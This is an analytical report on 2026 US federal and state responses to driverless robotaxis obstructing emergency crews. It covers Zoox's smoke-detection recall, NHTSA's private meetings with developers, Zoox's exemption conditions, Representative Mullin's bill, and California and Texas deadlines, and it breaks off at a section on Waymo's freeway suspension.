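Morrison explained his reasons in a Bloomberg interview the following week, which appeared in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) and TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). He said that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", and that the agency wanted "to set a bit of a mark" that obstructing them was unacceptable and start discussions from there.

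Morrison gave a fuller account on 30 July in San Diego, at a conference of the engineering body SAE. In the speech, *SAE ATS Keynote*, he said NHTSA would open defect investigations for safety problems specific to one manufacturer and issue calls to action for "general industry concerns". He added that a call to action "may precede defect investigations into individual developers". He argued that it was neither fair nor good policy to "play whack-a-mole" with enforcement without saying what the agency expected.

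Part of this argument is persuasive. If several companies' cars share a weakness, investigating them one by one would be slow, and a preliminary evaluation that took its full eight months would have run into March 2027. A letter can reach a company before its first bad incident. It also takes few agency resources and leaves NHTSA's powers intact, so the agency could still open an investigation if the meetings went badly.

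The argument about fairness is weaker, because Morrison did not state his expectations in measurable terms in the letter. He told developers that their technology must "get out of the way", but did not say how quickly a car should clear a path, how far it should stay from a fire scene or how soon staff should answer a police officer's call. In the Bloomberg interview he said he wanted objective standards under which a manufacturer could "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passed, but the agency was only aiming to finish them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

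It is also doubtful that this was a general industry concern, because most of the public evidence was about Waymo. By Morrison's own distinction, that pointed towards an investigation of Waymo. He may have had unpublished evidence about other developers, but an investigation would have put at least some of it on record. The meetings he proposed were private, and no rule required either side to report what was said.

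In March, Senator Markey had asked Morrison for a formal inquiry into remote assistance, but the July letter did not mention the subject.

### Looser rules and a sterner letter

Many commentators remarked on the timing. Axios observed that the administration was loosening federal rules to speed up deployment while "slapping robotaxis" for getting in the way. Silicon Canals called this a "regulatory paradox". Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way* (2026), an opinion piece by a writer openly hostile to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, made the same complaint under the heading "You can't have it both ways".

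In its press release about the letter, NHTSA listed proposals to change its standards on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, tyre labels and brakes, along with quicker exemptions for unusual vehicles. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reported that NHTSA had also published 14 deregulatory rules on 3 June, including changes to standards on roof strength and steering columns. Those 14 rules removed obsolete text after the agency had brought in replacement standards, so they are poor evidence of laxity.

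Most of the proposed changes have little to do with first responders, so relaxing the equipment rules does not contradict the demand for better driving. Whether a driverless car has windscreen wipers, for example, does not affect how it reacts to a siren. Morrison told Bloomberg that he wanted to keep the performance requirements and drop the parts that dictate design, so a car without a brake pedal would still have to stop within the required distance.

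The two policies conflict over manual controls. Jalopnik asked how responders would override a car with no pedals or levers, and the incidents of 2026 make that a serious question. In Austin and Dallas, an officer cleared the street by getting into the Waymo and driving it away. Neither officer could have done that in a Zoox, which has no steering wheel, or in Tesla's planned Cybercab, which the company has said it aims to deploy without traditional controls. Morrison wants cars that move out of the way by themselves, and if developers achieve that, the lack of manual controls will matter less. Until then, the rule changes would make it easier to deploy cars that police and firefighters can't drive away themselves, which has been their last resort.

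Jalopnik also suggested that NHTSA could "just take them off the roads" until it was satisfied. NHTSA cannot easily do that, because Waymo does not need a federal licence that the agency could withdraw. State regulators can act faster, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

### Responders, lawyers and companies

Jalopnik's writer called the letter "validation" for people who deal with the cars on the front line, but doubted that companies could find solutions in a month if they had not already done so. San Francisco's fire and police chiefs joined the mayor in backing a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat. Mullin presented the bill as building on the letter, and Fischer noted that it would add the deadlines and civil penalties that the letter lacked.

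Amy Witherite, a trial lawyer who founded Witherite Law Group, told Axios that Waymo calls every bad night an isolated incident, and that at some point a pattern becomes "a track record". Lawyers who sue over road accidents stand to gain from that view, and a federal official's statement that such cars endanger the public would be useful to them in court. But Morrison made the same point about repetition. Neither gave a rate that would show how Waymo's record compares with that of human drivers.

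Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters on the day of the letter and later declined to comment to Axios. It had little reason to speak, since Morrison had not accused it by name and a public defence would have confirmed that he meant Waymo.

The main public account of the industry's reaction came from Morrison, who had an interest in showing that his approach was working. In San Diego, he said that many developers had responded very positively, that several had already sent plans, and that one response was a recall.

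## Zoox's recall and the companies' meetings with NHTSA, July 2026

The recall Morrison mentioned in San Diego was almost certainly Zoox's, though he did not name the company. On 8 July, the date of the letter, Zoox told NHTSA that it was recalling all 105 of its driverless robotaxis because their software might miss heavy smoke at an emergency scene. Waymo had decided on its construction-zone recall a month earlier.

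### The fire scene of 20 June

The recall began with an incident on Saturday 20 June, when an empty Zoox car came to a fire hidden by heavy smoke before crews had put out any cones. The car drove into the scene, then braked hard and tried to steer away before stopping. A "teleguidance tactician", Zoox's name for a remote assistant, guided it as it reversed. First responders then placed cones across two of the three through-lanes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Zoox found no injuries.

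Zoox did not name the city in its report, but *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) placed the fire in Las Vegas. Zoox also did not say how long the car was at the scene, how close it came to anyone, or whether firefighters had to stop work to deal with it, so it is hard to tell whether the incident was a brief scare or a serious obstruction.

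An ADS can recognise an emergency scene from fire engines, cones and people in the road. On 20 June there were no cones, and smoke hid the fire engines and people. Smoke blocks a camera's view and scatters lidar's pulses. Radar penetrates smoke much better, but its image is too coarse to show a hose on the ground. A human driver would not have seen much more, but would have known that thick smoke across a street probably means a fire, and could have slowed down or turned off before reaching it. The Zoox car braked only after it had entered the scene, and Zoox did not say what made it brake.

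Zoox has given two slightly different accounts of whether its cars could detect and respond to heavy smoke before the recall. It told NHTSA that the new software "enhances existing capability" to do so. But in a statement to Bloomberg, carried in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, it said that the cars could already detect "active EV scenes" (EV presumably stands for emergency vehicle) and that the update was "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke", which suggests they could not do so before. Zoox spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause, but left the field for the cause blank on the form.

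Zoox also told NHTSA that it had experienced no other event of this kind. This offers limited reassurance, because a fleet of 105 cars will seldom encounter a smoke-filled street. If this was the only time its cars had encountered heavy smoke at a fire, they had failed in every such encounter. Zoox did not say how many it had found in its records.

Zoox's recall report may matter most for listing obstruction of first responders as a safety risk. It says that poor visibility near an emergency scene could increase the risk of a crash "or impede first responders", and NHTSA's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), repeats the point. Now that a manufacturer has said this in a recall report and the agency has accepted it, it is harder for a company to argue that delaying an ambulance is not a vehicle safety matter. A company could still argue this,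 since Zoox also named the risk of a crash and its filing does not bind anyone else.

### The interim measure and the update

Until the new software was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. It did not describe those measures, but they presumably depend on Zoox learning of a fire in time to route its cars around it. Waymo's flood restrictions in Atlanta had the same weakness. A car that reaches a fire before the crews have put out cones may well arrive before Zoox learns of the fire.

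It is also unclear when the extra protection began. In its first report, Zoox placed the start between 22 June and 8 July. In an amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on 16 July, Zoox wrote that it had introduced the measure "after its recall determination" of 7 July. Both statements can be true only if the measure started on 7 or 8 July. In that case, Zoox's cars ran for about two and a half weeks after the incident with no added protection. Waymo had restricted its cars on the day one of them was swept into a creek in San Antonio.

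Zoox released the new software to all the affected cars on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. Waymo began sending out its remedy more than two months after its first construction-zone incident. However, Zoox had one event to explain, while Waymo had 13 of at least two kinds.

Neither version of the report describes how Zoox tested the update. The company claims only that its cars can now detect heavy smoke "in certain situations", and it described the defect in the same limited way. This is probably just careful wording, since no detector works every time, but fire departments can't tell from it whether a Zoox car will now stop short of a smoke-filled street, or how much smoke would make it stop.

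### Whether the letter prompted the recall

Zoox decided on the recall before Morrison sent his letter, but the recall became public afterwards, on 17 July. Several news reports presented it as a consequence of the letter. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* said it came "directly after" his demand, and a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026) said Zoox recalled its fleet "following the letter".

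| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 June | A Zoox car enters the fire scene |
| 22 June | Zoox starts its investigation |
| 25 June | Zoox notifies NHTSA of the incident |
| Late June and early July | Zoox and NHTSA discuss how serious the incident was, how often such events happen and what caused it |
| 7 July | Zoox's Safety Committee decides on a recall |
| 8 July | Zoox files its report, and Morrison sends his letter |
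| 15 July | Zoox releases the new software |
| 17 July | The recall becomes public |
| 30 July | Morrison cites a recall as a response to his call to action |

The 7 July decision cannot have been a response to a letter dated 8 July. NHTSA staff may have told Zoox during their talks that a letter was coming, but Zoox does not mention this in its chronology. The letter also cannot have prompted the software work, because Zoox was developing the update while it investigated. At most, the letter may have sped up the release in the final week.

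The talks with NHTSA are a more likely influence. Officials were asking about severity, frequency and cause, which determine whether a fault is a safety defect, and Zoox would have known that they could open an investigation. But Zoox wrote that it had acted "voluntarily and proactively", and neither side has said whether the agency asked for a recall. Zoox might well have recalled the cars even without the talks. According to The Next Web, it had already issued several software recalls in 2025, over lane crossings, pedestrian detection and predictions of how other vehicles would move.

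Zoox also had a commercial reason to settle the matter quickly. It was waiting for NHTSA to decide whether it could charge fares, and an earlier permission covering a list of its cars was due to expire on 4 August. An unresolved safety problem at a fire scene would have been awkward for the company and the agency.

The Zoox incident may have influenced the warning. Thirteen days after Zoox reported it, Morrison listed smoke among the things that driverless cars had failed to recognise, and smoke was not the main difficulty in the Austin and Dallas cases.

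Morrison therefore gave his letter too much credit in San Diego when he counted a recall among the "very positive responses" to it. The Zoox recall is better evidence of the ordinary process at work, in which a company reports an incident, NHTSA asks questions and the company decides that it has a defect. Zoox made that decision 12 days after its report, without a public warning or a formal investigation.

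### Why NHTSA knew about the Zoox car

This process started only because Zoox had to report the incident to NHTSA under the Automated Vehicle Exemption Program, which lets companies demonstrate vehicles that do not meet federal standards. The Standing General Order on crashes would not have required a report, because the car did not hit anything.

NHTSA can learn much more this way. Its August 2025 terms for Zoox's demonstration fleet required the company to report any situation in which a listed car posed a risk to someone's safety, even without a crash (NHTSA, 2025). Reports were due within one business day if there was contact or an injury, and within five otherwise. A later letter may have covered the June car, but Zoox's report on Thursday 25 June would have met the five-day limit.

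Two of the reportable events come close to describing the obstruction that fire departments complain about:

- a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot proceed without outside help for more than two minutes;
- someone who was not already on board has to recover a car from a traffic lane.

Zoox also had to send monthly reports on unplanned help from remote staff, attempts to reach a safe stop and very hard braking, and to keep video of those events for at least four months. Senator Markey had asked seven companies how often their cars needed remote help, and none would say publicly. NHTSA was already entitled to much of this information from Zoox.

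Waymo would have had no comparable duty to tell NHTSA if one of its cars had driven into the same smoke and reversed out, because its cars need no exemption. NHTSA therefore had far more information about Zoox's fleet of 105 cars than about Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000.

The 2025 terms also banned driving in heavy smoke, but this did not prevent the June incident. NHTSA allowed a car to depart from the terms when it had to react safely to something unexpected, and the ban is of little use unless the car can detect smoke.

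### The July meetings

Morrison had promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July. On Thursday 30 July, he told the San Diego conference that NHTSA was meeting "several companies, starting this morning" to discuss their plans. He called the conversations so far "fruitful". Since the meetings had barely begun, he was probably referring mostly to earlier contacts, including the plans some developers had already sent.

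He did not name any of the companies or describe a single measure in their plans. The agency's announcement that day, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, sets out five policy changes and does not mention the meetings. The main facts about them therefore remained undisclosed:

- which companies took part, and whether Waymo and Tesla were among them;
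- what each company proposed, and by when;
- whether NHTSA accepted, rejected or asked for changes to any plan;
- how the agency would check that a company had done what it promised.

Before the letter, Waymo had already agreed to draw avoidance zones at least as large as cities requested, given its hotline staff more training, and changed how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in freeway construction zones. It may have offered NHTSA further changes in July, or presented the same ones again. Tesla's practice of letting its staff drive a stranded car remotely also predated the letter.

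Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep such plans private. A detailed plan might reveal software that a competitor could copy, and developers may be more open about their failures if they do not expect the press to report them. But much of what first responders need to know is not a trade secret. For example, Waymo or Tesla could publish a target for answering calls from emergency crews without revealing how its cars work.

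Morrison told the conference that transparency was important for road safety, and urged developers to be as open with state and local governments as he wanted them to be with NHTSA. City fire and police departments are best placed to judge whether a company's plan would work. That afternoon, the agency held a working session at the conference on first-responder interactions and ADS performance, where any attendee could contribute. The session was separate from the company meetings and did not make the plans public.

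The secrecy makes the plans much weaker than a recall. Zoox's software recall required it to describe the defect and the remedy in a public document and to send NHTSA progress reports for five years. A company that presented a plan in a private meeting took on no such duty and could later drop the plan without breaking any rule. Morrison said the agency would "keep a close eye" on the discussions to ensure they led to meaningful changes, but he gave no date for a review.

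Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, did speak publicly. On 10 August, the day Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas, she told Fox Business that driverless cars need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*). Zoox has less to lose from taking that position than its rivals do, because federal regulators already supervise it more closely.

### The Zoox exemption

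On the day the meetings began, NHTSA announced that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year for two years and charge passengers. The two-year maximum of 5,000 cars is almost 50 times the number Zoox had just recalled. Zoox still needs state and local approval. In California, it needs permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, Tolomia noted.

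To grant the exemption, NHTSA had to find that a car without mirrors, wipers or a brake pedal was as safe overall as one that met the standards. Morrison told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to ensure the ADS would "operate appropriately". The exemption is therefore not a finding that Zoox's cars behave well at fires, and NHTSA put its safeguards against bad driving into the exemption's conditions.

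According to the Reuters story and Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary, those conditions include several that could affect emergency crews:

- Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times, all of them in the United States.
- It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and supply video and police reports within set periods.
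- It must publish maps of where its cars operate.
- Its cars may not run in adverse weather.
- NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and can order every car to cease operating if it identifies an imminent safety risk.

The duty to report inappropriate stops is the most useful of these, because it applies even when a car blocks an ambulance without touching it. A fire department could use the maps to see whether it needs to train for Zoox's cars. The weather rule may cover heavy smoke, which NHTSA listed in 2025 among the adverse conditions in which Zoox could not operate. If the agency kept that definition, the cars' new ability to detect smoke should make the rule more effective.

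Baker Donelson calls the power to stop the whole fleet a "kill switch". This power would be valuable if a software update made every car dangerous at once, but NHTSA would have to use it carefully. When Waymo suspended its service during the San Francisco power cut, the cars already stuck at junctions stayed there. An order to cease operating would have to get the cars off the road rather than only stop them where they were.

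None of the conditions in the two accounts deals specifically with emergency scenes or sets a time within which a car must clear the way for a fire engine. That matters more for Zoox than for Waymo, because an officer cannot get in and drive a Zoox away. Zoox's 2025 terms required it to keep staff ready at all times to go to any car, take control of it and move it to a safe place. Zoox also had to train those staff and its remote assistants in emergency response. Such a rule can ensure that someone comes, but a Zoox employee would rarely be close enough to move a car within the 90 seconds or so that the officer in Austin needed to move the Waymo.

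Zoox's application covered emergency response. NHTSA says the public docket for the exemption includes the company's first-responder training, an emergency response guide and a rescue sheet. All three are dated 28 January 2026, nearly five months before the car drove into the smoke. NHTSA can add to Zoox's conditions as it learns more, so it could require the company to update this material, or set a limit on how long a car may block a crew.

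NHTSA may soon lose that power over such vehicles. It is rewriting the standards that cars like Zoox's cannot meet, and wrote in its 30 July announcement that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished. A company that does not need an exemption would not have to accept the reporting duties that come with one. Unless NHTSA writes similar duties into its general rules, it would then stop receiving the kind of report through which it learned of the Las Vegas fire within five days.

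## Federal guidance, a bill in Congress and state rules on emergency response

By the end of July 2026, NHTSA was preparing new voluntary guidance for developers of driverless cars. It was also preparing a binding standard for driving, which it hoped to finish by January 2029. A bill in Congress would set deadlines for answering emergency crews, and would do so much sooner than 2029. California already had such deadlines, which took effect on 1 July, a week before Morrison sent his letter.

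### The guidance docket

Morrison told the San Diego conference that he had signed a notice opening a public comment docket on replacing NHTSA's 2017 guidance. The agency plans to release draft chapters one at a time, take comments on each and then combine them, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The docket will stay open for at least a year, so final guidance is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

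Morrison named emergency responder interactions first among the planned topics, ahead of remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. NHTSA announced the docket without a draft chapter and gave no date for the chapter on emergency responders. It scheduled another workshop for 1 December, so it evidently did not expect to finish the guidance by then. Emergency responders had already been one of nine topics at a workshop it held in November 2025.

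Federal guidance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking a rule or being fined. In 2017 NHTSA also urged states not to write its guidance into their own laws, a request the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed in *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*. States don't have to comply, but if NHTSA repeats the request, a chapter on emergency responders may stay voluntary in every state.

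The chapter could still supply the figures missing from Morrison's letter, such as how quickly a car should clear a path and how soon a company should answer a police officer. A fire department could then hold a company to those figures in negotiations, and an injured person's lawyer could argue that ignoring them was careless.

### A driving test for cars

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for ADSs. It expects them to become one or more binding Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the three conditions that federal law sets for such a standard: it must meet a need for vehicle safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms.

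The demand for objective terms suits a system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA checks them later, because both need a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. A regulator that approves cars before they go on sale can use its judgement about whether a design is good enough.

The wording of Morrison's letter therefore can't serve as a standard. He wanted cars to "respond appropriately" to emergency scenes, but two engineers watching the same car could disagree about whether it had. An objective test would need fixed conditions and a measurable result. For example, a fire engine might approach from behind at 30 mph with its lights and siren on, and the car would have ten seconds to leave the lane. NHTSA could write a similar test for a car that is halfway through a U-turn when it meets an ambulance, as happened in Austin.

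Hand signals would be harder to test. A mechanical dummy could repeat a gesture exactly, but a company could train its cars to recognise the dummy without making them much better at understanding a tired firefighter in the rain. NHTSA could reduce this problem by varying the gestures, lighting and clothing, though each variation would make the test longer and more expensive.

Morrison said the agency would ask for comments on a list of "behavioral competencies", things an automated car must be able to do, with a measure and a test method for each. NHTSA has invited companies to help develop the tests at its research centre in Ohio. It is also funding ASCEND, a consortium run with SAE, under a three-year, $5 million partnership that Fischer described. Competency standards are the consortium's top priority, and Morrison wants them within the first year.

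Morrison hopes to finish the federal standard before the consortium's three years end in mid-2029. If the competency work takes much longer than a year, NHTSA will have to write its proposal without it or miss the target. Morrison did not promise that the first competencies would include emergency scenes.

A global regulation on automated driving already exists, and the United States voted for it at the United Nations on 24 June 2026, along with China, Japan and Europe. It relies heavily on a company's safety management and safety case. Five weeks after the vote, Morrison called it "not nearly robust enough for US regulations" because it lacks objective tests. But objective tests cover only the situations their writers thought of, so a car could pass every test on NHTSA's list and still get in the way at a kind of emergency the list omits. A safety case is supposed to address such situations.

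A vehicle standard may also be a poor way to regulate the company operating the car. NHTSA can test whether a car yields to a siren, but how quickly the company answers the phone depends on staffing, which can change from night to night.

### The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act

Staffing and communication are the main subjects of a bill that Rep. Kevin Mullin announced in San Francisco in July. The *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that make or operate vehicles with an ADS, from Level 3 upwards. Its duties would begin at different times after enactment:

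- **90 days:** Each company must run a hotline for emergency responders at all hours and respond to callers within 30 seconds.
- **180 days:** Driverless cars must comply with a geofence notice within two minutes of its issue. A notice can last up to 72 hours, and the official who issued it can extend it.
- **180 days:** Companies must file an emergency response guide and a short rescue sheet with the Department of Transportation, which must publish them within ten days.
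- **Two years:** The department must issue a rule on how companies enable responders to do such things as move, disable and tow a car.

Companies would have one more year to comply with the final rule, and the department could grant another year for cars already on the road, so the last of these duties could take effect four years after enactment. The hotline and geofence duties could take effect before the final rule.

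Before operating in a new area, a company would have to give its guide, its rescue sheet and a named contact to every first responder agency there. The guide would have to explain how to tell whether the ADS is on, how to free passengers and how to obtain the car's video after an incident. The video could settle disputes like the one over the Dallas fire.

A company would face the civil penalties in the vehicle safety law if it broke the hotline or geofence rules, failed to give local agencies its guide, or failed to comply with the final rule.

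The bill defines an "unplanned stoppage event" to include a car interfering with first responders, but it does not prohibit such events, limit how long they last or require companies to report them. Companies would only have to explain in their guides how responders should handle these events. The NHTSA rule due after two years could set a time limit for moving a car, but the bill does not require one.

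Mullin introduced his bill, H.R. 10033, on 3 August, and it went to the House committees on transportation and on energy and commerce. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10033 (119th)* (2026) lists it as in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Fischer pointed out in July that lawmakers could instead add its provisions to the bill renewing federal transport funding, which Congress has to pass eventually.

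### California's deadlines

California passed its own law on the subject, AB 1777, in September 2024. Its main duties began to apply on 1 July 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), which reproduces the text. A company that runs cars without a person inside must keep a telephone line open for emergency officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road, and must fit each car with a two-way voice device. Officials must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds through either one.

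The person who answers must know where the car is and what it is doing, and be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This is stricter than Mullin's hotline, where the person who answers need only be able to coordinate with someone who has those powers. The law makes no exception for busy periods, so a company would break it by leaving dispatchers on hold during a power cut, as Waymo did in December 2025.

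Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can send a geofence notice, which the law calls an emergency geofencing message. They can identify the area by address, junction or coordinates, and they decide how long the notice lasts. Within two minutes of receiving the notice, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. A city that wants to use the system must first notify the company, which has 30 business days to provide the information needed to set it up.

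The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a company can meet it while a car is still stuck in traffic inside the area. Under Mullin's bill, the cars themselves would have to comply within two minutes, although they could keep driving to get out of the area. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had drafted a broader definition of the avoidance area, but companies and others objected that it went further than the law. The department agreed and narrowed it, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

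Wider regulations that the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 provide most of the means of enforcement. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can reduce the size of a company's fleet, limit the hours, roads or weather in which its cars drive, or require a person in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it can restrict or suspend the permit immediately if it decides that the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company can then ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

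The DMV may also immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their ADS, so the state can act as soon as a company has admitted a fault to NHTSA. This also gives companies a reason to finish a software fix before they declare a recall, which could delay when the public learns of the fault.

Since 1 July, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's behaviour was dangerous. The notice carries no fine. It also creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*.

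Philip Koopman thought the lack of a fine mattered little. He said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a ticket for several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company," that keeping score might be motivation enough, and that the important thing was what happened as a result. That will depend on the DMV, which can ask a company for video and sensor data about each notice and restrict its permit if the notices accumulate.

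The notices could also provide some of the missing evidence about obstruction, because failing to yield to an emergency vehicle is a traffic offence. Some cases will go unrecorded because only peace officers can issue notices, not the paramedics in a blocked ambulance. A separate rule requires companies to send the DMV quarterly reports on cars that became immobilised. NHTSA is drafting a rule to make its crash-reporting order permanent, but unless the agency widens the order's scope, California will have much better records of stuck cars than the federal government.

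The League of California Cities supported SB 1246, a state bill to set standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend incidents locally. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the League, wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene when a car caused an obstruction. On 19 August the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly.

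### Texas's permits

Texas took a lighter approach in a 2025 law, *S.B. No. 2807*. A company now needs state authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. It must also file a plan telling emergency crews how to contact a support specialist, how to move or tow a car and how to tell whether the automated driving system is engaged. The specialist must be available whenever the cars are operating, but the law sets no time limit for answering and does not mention geofence notices.

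The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles put its rules into effect on 27 February 2026, two days before the Austin shooting, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May. While the department was writing the rules, Austin asked that companies also give city safety staff a 24-hour emergency telephone number and email address for setting up exclusion zones, and train local crews before launching a service. The department replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that these requests were outside its authority. It gave much the same answer to Dallas, which had asked for a standard format for the emergency plans.

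Texas is stricter than California in that police can give the company an ordinary citation when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. But Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses in Austin despite citations, so citations alone may not change much.

The motor vehicle department can act against bad driving only if a car is not in safe operational condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then send the company a notice and allow a "reasonable period" to correct the problem. If the company certifies that it has done so, the matter ends. If not, the department can issue a suspension or restriction, but the company has ten days to request a review and the department has another ten to complete it. The order does not take effect until then.

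The department can immediately suspend a company that fails to update its documents, but not one whose cars are driving dangerously. It also interprets the law as letting it regulate individual vehicles, not whole fleets. That approach works much better for a broken sensor on one car than for a software fault shared by several hundred.

### A car stopped across an ambulance's route

The table compares the federal proposals with the two states' rules.

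| | Status | Answering emergency crews | Geofence notices | Consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA guidance | Docket opened at the end of July 2026 for a year | Chapters planned on emergency responders and remote assistance | Not yet known | None, because it is voluntary |
| Federal driving standard | Work announced 10 March 2026, with completion hoped for by January 2029 | Probably outside a vehicle standard | Probably outside a vehicle standard | Recall and civil penalties |
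| Mullin bill | In committee | Hotline response within 30 seconds | Cars comply within two minutes, for up to 72 hours, renewable | Federal fines of up to $27,874 per violation |
| California | Main duties in force since 1 July 2026 | Telephone and in-car voice link answered within 30 seconds | Company instructs its fleet within two minutes, for as long as the official specifies | Notices of noncompliance without a fine; permit restrictions or suspension, immediate if there is an imminent hazard |
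| Texas | Compliance required since 28 May 2026 | Specialist available, with no time limit | No duty | Traffic citations; suspension or restriction after a chance to correct the problem |

In California, a police officer who uses a driverless car's voice device must be able to reach an operator within 30 seconds. The officer can then tell the operator to move the car or release it, but the state sets no limit on how long that may take. In Dallas, the constable waited more than a minute for an answer and then another two minutes and eight seconds for control of the car. California's rule would have cut the first wait by at least half but would not have limited the second.

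A dispatcher could also send a geofence notice, which would do little to free the ambulance but could keep more cars from joining the blockage. In Austin, the Waymo got in the way about eight minutes after the first emergency call. Under a two-minute rule, dispatchers would have had roughly six minutes to send a notice in time for the company to redirect the car.

Afterwards, the officer could issue a notice of noncompliance and mark it as a priority, so that the DMV would have it within a day of the company receiving it. The DMV could then demand the car's data and, if it found an imminent hazard, immediately restrict the company's fleet. It would probably want evidence of a wider problem before taking the whole fleet off the road because of one car.

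In Austin, the officer could call the company's specialist, but the state sets no deadline for the company to answer. Police could also write a ticket. The city could send its usual geofence notice, but the company could decline to follow it. "We can't regulate, but we do have an expectations document," a city official told the Austin Monitor.

Whether the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles could do more would depend on how it interprets the injury test. It told police in its *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) that serious bodily injury includes injuries that create a substantial risk of death. A patient bleeding in a blocked ambulance faces such a risk, but the company could argue that the original injury, not its car, created it. Even if the department rejected that argument, the company would have time to fix the fault before any suspension.

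Mullin's bill would give Austin the 30-second hotline and two-minute geofence rules that California already has. But a company that answered the hotline in 20 seconds and followed every notice would owe no penalty under the bill for the blockage, even if the car stayed there for half an hour. NHTSA currently has no power to order an individual Waymo out of the road, and its remedies, investigation and recall, take at least weeks.

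None of these rules sets a time limit for a car to get out of an ambulance's way. Legislators had good reason to start with telephone calls and geofence notices, because these are easy to time and do not depend on the street layout. But a prompt answer helps an ambulance crew only if the car then moves out of the way.

### One national rule or local control

In a 22 July letter quoted by Fischer, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Duffy also wanted mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. Morrison argued in San Diego that a uniform performance standard would encourage innovation, because developers now face differing state and local laws.

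There is a good practical case for uniform rules. Waymo runs similar software in every city, and a car should not have to respond to a siren differently in each state. If every city used its own format for geofence notices, companies would have to build and test a connection to each one, and mistakes would be more likely. Fire crews would also benefit if every company's rescue sheet looked the same. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association and Lyft have also supported uniformity within a state by backing the Texas rules, which give cities no regulatory role.

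The cities argue that their own crews have to deal with the cars. Police and firefighters know which streets are too narrow for a fire engine to pass a stopped car, and when a parade or fireworks display will fill the streets. After several traffic jams involving driverless cars, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state's transportation secretary to require proof that the cars were ready for large crowds and unusual traffic, KQED reported. Austin identified the need for a 24-hour contact and exclusion zones months before the shooting, but it had no power to require them, and the state agency it asked said it couldn't either.

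These positions are easier to reconcile than they seem in the argument over pre-emption. A national rule could set the format of a geofence notice and the deadline for obeying it, while local officials decide when and where to issue one. Mullin's bill would divide the work this way. It describes its requirements as minimum standards and has no clause overriding stricter state rules.

The federal driving standard could cause more conflict, because states could not keep different rules on any aspect of performance it covered. California's rules on telephone lines and geofence notices would probably survive, because they govern what a company does rather than how its cars perform. A state rule on how quickly a car must yield to a siren might not survive, even if the federal limit were more lenient.

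Duffy asked for pre-emptive authority in 2026, but NHTSA does not expect to finish its driving standard until close to 2029. If Congress displaced state rules in the meantime without replacing them with deadlines like Mullin's, a dispatcher in San Francisco could lose the right to an answer within 30 seconds and have only voluntary guidance to rely on.

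## Waymo's freeway suspension and federal action, August to December 2026

In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, shortly after two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. One car tried to get past police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and three others drove into a construction closure on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips across the country and announced two recalls on the same day, one of them over police hand signals. NHTSA opened an inquiry that month into an older Waymo recall, but it does not appear to have opened one into interference with first responders.

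### The traffic break on Interstate 280

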